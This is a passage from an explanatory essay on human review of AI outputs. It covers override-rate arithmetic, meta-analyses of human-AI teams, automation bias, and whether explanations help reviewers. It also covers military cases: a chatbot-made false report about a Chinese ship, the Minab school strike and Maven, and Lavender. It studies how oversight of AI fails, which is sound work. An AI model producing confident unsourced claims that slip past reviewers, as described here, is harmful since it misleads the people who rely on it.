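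Suppose the bank's analyst overrides 50% of the software's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones, a ratio of 10. If the software errs in 10% of cases, the ratio has to exceed 9 for her review to reduce errors, and her review cuts the error rate to 9.5%. If the bank buys better software that errs in 2% of cases, the ratio has to exceed 49. With the same override rates, her review raises the error rate to 5.9%, because in 1,000 cases she corrects 10 of the new software's 20 errors and adds 49 of her own.

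Like the DocBot arithmetic, the formula counts all errors equally. If the 2% system were screening for cancer, the same review might prevent 10 missed cancers but cause 49 extra tests. A hospital that considers a missed cancer more than about five times as bad as an extra test should keep the reviewer.

The formula also holds d and f fixed, but people adapt. An analyst who learns that the new software is usually right will probably override it less. If she overrides 1% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the final error rate is 2.2%, so her review does little harm but still doesn't help. If she trusts the software so much that she never overrides it, her review changes nothing.

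### People and AI together

A meta-analysis can combine experiments on human review by converting their results to a common scale. An often-used scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On the measures the experimenters chose, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39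 to −0.07).

The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). In creation tasks, where people made something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination showed a small gain (0.19). With only 34 effects, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who create something can leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then settled on one answer. An intelligence analyst does both kinds of work, so she may gain from a tool that drafts the background to her report and still judge poorly whether the tool's 85% forecast is right.

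The result also depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). One study in the analysis used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

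The AI was wrong equally often in both tasks, so the results differed because of how people used its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If they are right, many organisations add human review where it is least likely to help, because they bought the system for being better than their staff at the task.

Those experiments mostly predate the spread of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working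 alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). People checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the exact figures may contain errors. But almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, which makes the agreement between the two more convincing.

Human-AI combinations in the newer analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The finding applies more to a bank whose software scores payments while its analysts telephone customers than to one whose analysts score the same payments again.

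### Accepting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept a wrong output, which these averages do not show. They ran three experiments at the Wharton School with a total of 1,372 participants and found what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of these 359 people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

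People working alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those who could use a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

In the formula's terms, they overrode 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. Reviewers with that ratio would worsen the results of any system that errs in fewer than about 27% of cases. This estimate is generous to the reviewers, because the problems had open-ended answers and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still replace it with another wrong one. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but its age matters little here because the researchers chose its errors.

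"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this, because nobody told the participants that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and relying on a source that is usually right is reasonable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Their confidence results are more worrying. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers, and a reviewer with the same confidence would have little reason to recheck bad advice.

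The second experiment added time pressure. Right advice offset part of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while wrong advice made them less accurate with or without the pressure. A short deadline therefore makes a good system more useful, but it doesn't help people catch a bad system's mistakes. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This improved performance and may have weakened the tendency to surrender, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. A bank probably wouldn't solve the problem just by paying reviewers a bonus for correct reviews.

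### Professionals with a biased adviser

Professionals might resist bad advice better than volunteers solving puzzles. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The study, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, examined whether human overseers prevent discrimination by an AI.

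The researchers first recruited 528 people as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. They used these results to train models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The professionals then chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they chose did well. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model and a third from the generic one.

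The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Some overrode fair advice to suit such preferences, so an override can add discrimination as well as remove it.

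The Commission has described the result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases, which helps to reconcile these accounts. Tossing a coin to choose between two applicants would match a clear recommendation half the time. The professionals did not obey the AI blindly, but they failed as a safeguard because they gave biased advice about the same weight as fair advice.

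The professionals could see the problem, so opacity cannot explain this failure. The researchers told them that the generic model took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". But the participants had a financial reason to accept the generic model's advice, since it was the more accurate model in the researchers' tests. In later interviews, they said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the model. Reviewers who can see that an output is unfair still need a clear instruction to put fairness first, from an employer that actually wants them to follow it.

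### What explanations add

The Joint Research Centre did not test what would have happened without the plus and minus signs. Other experiments compare people who receive only an AI's advice with people who receive the same advice and an explanation. Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of this and related designs in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). All of them involved classification, such as deciding whether a review is genuine.

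People with advice and explanations did much better than people with no help (0.52). Most of the benefit came from the AI's advice, and adding explanations to it improved results by only 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16), on data from 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a random participant with an explanation would outscore a random participant with only the advice between 52 and 53 times in 100.

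Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations added 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where the result was compatible with no effect. The type of explanation made no significant difference, although attributions such as those from LIME and SHAP added 0.11 and counterfactuals added nothing measurable (−0.02).

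These findings cast doubt on software that attaches reasons to a neural network's score, but they provide little evidence about Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read. In most of the studies, the explanations were produced for an opaque model after it had been trained. People also saw the explanations while making individual decisions, rather than while reviewing the whole model beforehand.

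Vaccaro and colleagues found in their newer analysis that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. Their earlier analysis had found no such effect. Haag's comparison tests this more directly because it compares people in the same study with and without explanations, whereas the association in the newer analysis could come from other differences between studies. But explanations may still help a great deal in some of the tasks that Haag averaged together.

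Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found one such task. They split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI's answer to each. The AI was right on six questions and wrong on four in every group, but the groups differed in what else they saw.

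| What participants saw | Right answers overridden (f) | Wrong answers corrected (d) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 37.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 45.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 31.7% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI alone would have scored 60%. With an error rate of 40%, review helps only if d/f exceeds 1.5. Only the group that read the language model's explanations exceeded this threshold, with a ratio of 4.4. The other groups made the AI's answers worse. The group that read explanations still corrected fewer than half of the errors. If it reviewed a system with a 10% error rate and overrode correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, it would raise the error rate to about 15%.

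The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles, in which people had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. In an experiment with 100 participants, accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly over showing the answer alone. In a smaller experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

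One plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check an explanation of a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Similarly, the fraud analyst can easily check "first payment to this country" against the customer's file, but would find it harder to verify "unusual combination of features." The LSAT study had only 20 people in each group, so other researchers need to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

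Explanations may also make people too trusting. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their first judgment after seeing an AI's recommendation, and about half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers had tampered with some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. They counted how often people abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation.

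People who found the AI more transparent made harmful changes of mind more often. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency directly reduced these changes (−0.255). But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, which together increased them (0.428). The net effect was an increase of 0.173.

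This evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not the feeling of transparency, and people who already trust AI may both call it transparent and follow it. The explanations themselves correlated only weakly with harmful changes (0.105), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Perceived transparency also correlated with beneficial changes of mind (0.174), almost exactly as strongly as with harmful ones. The experiment supports the view that people who feel they understand a system follow it more, whether it is right or wrong, but it does not establish that showing an explanation causes the harm.

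### Deciding before seeing the advice

Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the advice helped in the experiments that Green cited, but not in the heart-sound trial. Results for other remedies are also mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Interventions made people better at this in seven studies, made them worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

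Under the formula, extra friction can backfire if slower, more sceptical reviewers reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. If the bank's analyst goes from overriding 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones to 60% and 7%, she catches more errors, but the ratio of those rates drops from 10 to 8.6. With software that errs in 10% of cases, the final error rate rises from 9.5% to 10.3%, which is worse than the 10% without review.

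People can also be reluctant to give up a first judgment. In the smaller puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. With each extra point of confidence in that first answer, the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42%. Keeping a first answer sometimes protects a correct one, but these participants rejected good advice too often. They finished with about 49% of the puzzles right, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Matschak and colleagues also asked for a judgment first. Over twelve cases, their participants made on average about one harmful change of mind and 0.6 beneficial ones. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the advice from the start, so they do not measure its effect, but they show that recording a judgment first is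 not enough to make people use advice well.

The first judgment is better used to find the cases that need more work. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 of 100 cases. DocBot is right in 18 of these and the doctor in eight, so the 26 disputed cases contain eight of DocBot's ten errors. The hospital can send them for another test or to a second doctor. If this gives the right answer in more than 18 of the 26, patients do better than with DocBot alone.

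This works only if the doctor decides before she sees DocBot's diagnosis. If she sees it first and tends to go along with it, she will disagree with DocBot less often and accept more of its errors. It also fails where the doctor and DocBot make the same mistakes for the same reason.

A related method uses the AI's own uncertainty to decide when a person should choose. Cohen and colleagues applied it retrospectively to the larger puzzle experiment, using the AI's answer when its most likely option was well ahead of the next and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the AI's probabilities and decided every case themselves. Because this calculation reused the same participants' answers, the method still needs a proper trial. The EDPS's warning also applies, since a system can be confident and wrong.

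### From the laboratory to the analyst's desk

Working analysts differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make them better or worse reviewers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A fraud analyst knows her customers and can telephone them, whereas someone judging a used car from a few facts on a screen has only those facts. In the bird experiment, people who were good at the task corrected most of the AI's errors, and an analyst with evidence of her own may do the same. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had relevant experience, but their task was unlike real recruitment because they had to pick strangers who would be good at adding numbers.

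Other differences make reviewers look better in the experiments than they would at work. Researchers used AI that was wrong in 40% or 50% of cases so that they could collect enough data quickly. In a bank it may be wrong in 2%, and Bainbridge's point about attention suggests that people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The car-price task took participants about 14 minutes on average, so it could not show the effects of boredom, pressure from a queue or gradual loss of skill. In many of the experiments, people also decided once before seeing the advice and again after it, which gave them a chance to think independently that an analyst looking at a flagged payment doesn't get.

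Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent those used in practice. Their analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. This matters for intelligence work, where an analyst may be unable to read a million intercepted messages without software, and the software may have no access to a human source.

An organisation therefore can't take d and f from an experiment and has to measure them in its own reviews. The bank could take 1,000 reviewed outputs from the software that errs in 2% of cases, investigate whether each output was right, and count the analyst's overrides. The sample would contain only about 20 wrong outputs. If she overrode 10 of them, the true value of d could be from about 27% to 73%. If she also overrode 49 of the 980 right outputs, f would be between about 4% and 7%. Even the most favourable combination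 gives a ratio of d to f below 20, far short of the 49 her review needs to reduce errors. With the older software, which errs in 10% of cases, the same override rates in a sample of 1,000 would give a ratio between about 6 and 16. Her review needs a ratio above 9 in that case, so the bank would have to check more outputs to find out whether it reduces errors.

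## Whether review holds up under wartime speed and volume

A bank can measure how well its analyst reviews flags by investigating 1,000 of those flags afterwards. An army at war has less time for each decision, may never learn whether the decision was right, and faces an opponent who gains from delay. These pressures make review harder and are also the best argument for loosening it.

### The argument from speed

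The war in Ukraine shows most clearly how wartime speed strains human review. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Russia was testing and deploying drones there that can identify and strike targets without an operator's final decision, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. If a Ukrainian crew must send a picture to an officer and wait for permission to fire, the target may move before she answers, or a drone that needs no permission may hit the crew first. If jamming cuts the radio link, no answer comes. The side that insists on approval then loses lives as a result. Looser supervision has victims too. In July, one of the Russian drones struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.

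Commanders have more data than their staff can read. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. He said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*). One of these tools, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 sources of data. If staff leave data unread, they may miss a report that would have saved civilians, so a slower process isn't necessarily more careful.

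The third pressure is a shortage of people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the programme from which Maven grew, describes targeting as a dying career field that he could barely staff in 2017. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, offers software as the remedy. He claims that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut 4,000 working hours to four. Sankar is describing his own company's product, and his claim doesn't cover how many errors each method makes.

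In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned these arguments into policy with an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give three million civilian and military personnel leading AI models at all levels of classification. Such barriers include reviews as well as procedures that only waste time. The Pentagon later announced that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil platform, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

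The argument from speed is convincing where the threat is fast. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) gives the example of automated air defences, which can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of conditions that people have set in advance. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory supervision. The argument is weaker for a barracks, which will still be there tomorrow. A commander may want to hit many such buildings at once, before the enemy can disperse, but people don't have to review the targets on the day of the strike.

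Faster targeting could still be worth having if it also spared civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the military introduced the software. Other features of a campaign can change at the same time, so the rise alone doesn't prove that Maven caused it, but it doesn't support the claim that AI makes strikes safer.

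### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot. Their account relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the underlying intelligence originated answered CNN's requests for comment, so the details below are unconfirmed.

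The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave the chatbot information about the ship's manifest along with secret signals intelligence and open-source material. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, an error the analyst could have caught by comparing the answer with the manifest. TechRadar notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

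The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Writing the report without AI would have given the analyst another chance to check the findings, because ODNI's standards require analysts to describe the sources behind a judgment, and they have to find those sources first. A chatbot can produce a report in the standard format without anyone finding the sources. The report may look like any other, leaving readers unable to tell a chatbot's guess from an intercepted message.

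A supervisor could have asked for the evidence before the report went out, but it is not publicly known what checks took place. The officers who received the report could also have asked, but instead they prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

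Accounts of the discovery differ. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's report does not explain how it happened. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

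People were in the loop throughout, in Baum and Laux's sense. The report could not have existed without the analyst, and no one would have boarded the ship without an order. The last check worked because someone went back to the original intelligence and a boarding takes time to prepare. If the same report had led to a missile strike, there might have been no time to check it again.

People had to see what the chatbot had been working from to find its error, but they didn't have to understand the chatbot itself. The main failure was therefore lost provenance, meaning that readers could no longer trace a statement to its source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing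 less of the source. McMahon's "evasive driving" example concerned the same problem.

One false report doesn't show how often chatbots mislead analysts, but a source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials said that no single set of rules governs how analysts use the tools. GenAI.mil users entered tens of millions of prompts in five months, so even very rare errors matter. If one prompt in a million led to a false report as serious as this one, ten million prompts would lead to ten such reports.

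### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

Other counts of the dead vary. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* gives 155 children and staff, while *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. In March, Common Dreams had reported at least 175 dead, and Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) gives nearly 200. "More than 150" fits all of these counts, but 155,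 168 and "at least 175" cannot all be correct.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and by October officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most information about the causes therefore comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

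Satellite images support part of their account. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 at the latest, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly coloured walls, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but the main American database for choosing targets still listed the site as a Guards facility.

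An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

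The final preparations then removed several chances to find the error. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. The Pentagon had made cuts of about 90% to its teams for limiting civilian harm, and had reduced Centcom's from ten people to one, according to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*. Nobody from Centcom's team checked the site. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

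Haste made the error harder to catch but didn't cause it. American intelligence had more than six years to move the analyst's note from one system to another. Judging by the earlier reviews, a slower process using the same database could have approved the same target.

An explanation might not have helped either, as in Petrov's case. "Listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility" would have accurately explained why the site was a target, but a reviewer would have learned more from the date of the last image.

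### What Maven contributed

Before the strike, staff entered the site into Maven along with many other potential targets. Bloomberg's sources said some staff relied too heavily on Maven to warn them if the data were outdated or contradictory, but Bloomberg did not find that AI chose the school or ordered the attack. If the sources are right, these staff showed automation bias. It is unclear why they expected such warnings, but Palantir could have corrected the expectation by telling them what the software did and did not check, without explaining how any model worked.

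Others deny that AI was to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* (Mehr News Agency) reports that the senator saw no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting, but wanted to know for certain. Sankar said that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, but that people should wait for the final investigation.

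"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" are compatible, because trusting software to catch something it doesn't catch is a human error. The dispute is over whether Centcom's staff trusted the software in this way. Reports also differ on how many targets the software proposed. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, instead reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Neither figure shows whether the software suggested the school.

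Good records would be enough to answer these questions. According to Hehir, when journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. A log like the one Darapaneni and colleagues describe would have shown whether it was.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons not to strike a target, and search for inconsistencies that people might miss. These functions will help only if they use information outside the target database. Checking the entry against Google Maps, as some targeting experts have proposed, could have flagged the school, whereas rereading the same entry would have confirmed the mistake. The new checks also give staff more reason to expect warnings, which makes any missing warning more dangerous.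 Centcom could test the checks by planting outdated entries and counting how many are caught, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose for human reviewers.

### 86 seconds for each target

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have about 86 seconds for each, which might be enough to read a database entry but hardly enough to question it.

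The calculation assumes that one team did all the work. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes per target, and 42 teams would have had an hour. It also assumes that review began when the bombing did, but the approvals may have taken place over the preceding weeks or years. If planners had vetted 900 of the targets beforehand, one team would have had more than 14 minutes for each of the other 100. Nobody can calculate how long Centcom's reviewers spent on the school without knowing its staffing and schedule.

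Parallel teams or earlier vetting might not have saved the school at Minab. Twenty teams that consult the same database will repeat the same error. Earlier vetting leaves more time for each site, but the result can go out of date. A review that correctly classified the Minab site as a naval compound became wrong when part of the compound became a school. For a fixed site, a brief check of a recent image can be more useful than a long review of one that is seven years old.

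Preparation also becomes harder as a war continues. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the United States hit over 3,000 targets in the first days, and that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. Planners can examine known buildings before a war, but they discover some targets only after it starts. Reviewers have little time to check those targets, and Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that a deadline won't make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

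### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that, early in the war, Israeli soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system designed to identify members of Hamas. According to Keating, they did so despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

The Israeli army denied this in a statement that April, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

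If +972's sources are right, the approvals did almost nothing to reduce errors, and up to 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked were not members of Hamas. The army would have known this error rate from testing, even without seeing how the system produced its results, but the system's opacity could have hidden which people were wrongly marked. To identify them, reviewers would have needed evidence from other sources and time to examine it.

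If the army is right, its analysts had both the duty and the means to reject a name. But a rule requiring independent examination doesn't prove that the examination took place. The best evidence would be a record of how often analysts rejected names and how often they were right to do so.

### Redesigning review

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September 2026 to examine the human-rights and humanitarian implications of military AI (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and critics at the hearing feared that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

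Their warning fits both American cases, although authentication failed in different ways. The ship report reached commanders before anyone had adequately checked its source. At Minab, people had checked the site repeatedly over the years, but against an incorrect record. More time would have helped in the first case, but in the second, reviewers also needed different information.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer recognised the Minab strike as a familiar hazard of semi-autonomous warfare. An army that needs speed still needs to verify its targets.

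Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it instead of abandoning it. He wants allied governments to agree on which judgments must remain human, and to do so before they fully integrate AI decision-support systems. He also wants them to use the technology to improve oversight as well as to speed up strikes.

His example is the division of labour in British targeting. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike on an enemy commander in a crowded district might still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. No fixed rule settles that choice, so it is well suited to human judgment. But both advisers need to know what is in the building. If the file lists a school as a naval facility,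 they can each reason well and still approve the strike.

Software could help reviewers check the facts about each target by comparing it with maps and recent images. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets as doubtful, one team could spend almost 29 minutes on each doubtful target in 24 hours, instead of 86 seconds on every target. This would be a better use of the team's time if the comparison caught most of the serious errors. The team would still have to examine a random sample of the other 950.

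A command could also set different default rules for different types of target. An air-defence system may have to fire at an incoming missile unless someone stops it, since waiting could be fatal. For a fixed building, the rule could be that no strike goes ahead until a person has confirmed its current use from an image taken within, say, the past month. That would slow strikes, and in a long campaign there might not be enough satellites or analysts to meet the deadline. A commander would have to ask for an exception and give a reason.

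These changes require staff. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, but a one-person civilian-harm team cannot verify 1,000 targets. Congress can at least ask what protections exist. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether and when people reviewed AI output, and whether anyone had verified the school as a target. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed further questions about AI targeting and civilian protection in November. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it.

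### Which failures came from opacity

In the ship case, if the chatbot had accurately shown which words in the manifest it mistook for nuclear components, the analyst or a later reader might have noticed the mistake. The software's opacity may therefore have been one cause. But the original intelligence was enough to expose the error, and readers of the finished report were apparently no longer looking at it. The analyst's reliance on the chatbot and the pressure to produce reports quickly may have made this more likely.

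On the evidence so far, a transparent system would have made little difference at Minab. The target database was out of date, the correction was in another system, and the people who might have connected the two were short of time or had lost their jobs. Staff may also have misunderstood what Maven checked, but they could have learned that from a manual or a test.

Lavender is harder to classify because the army disputes what the system was and how its analysts used it. If +972's account is right, opacity could have made individual errors hard to identify, but people chose to keep approving names despite a known error rate. A more transparent system would have made better review possible, but it would not have given reviewers the time or the instruction to do it.

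## Who answers for a decision that an opaque system shaped

Journalists have traced the Minab strike to an outdated database entry, but that does not settle who should answer for it, because many people and offices contributed to the mistake. One reason to have a person approve each decision is to keep responsibility from being spread so widely. If one officer must approve a target, she answers for it, whether or not she could see how the software chose it.

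### A name on the decision

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them controls what it does. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, nobody may have enough control over its behaviour to deserve blame for it. Opacity widens the gap because people who cannot tell why a system gave an output can hardly predict what it will do next.

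Suppose the bank's software freezes an honest customer's account and she misses her rent. She may want to know why, to get her money back, or to see someone blamed. The bank can compensate her without understanding the software, and lawmakers can make it pay whether or not anyone was careless. But it is unfair to blame someone for a mistake they could neither foresee nor prevent, so an analyst who signed off on the freeze can fairly be blamed only if she had a real chance to recognise the mistake.

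### Blame without control

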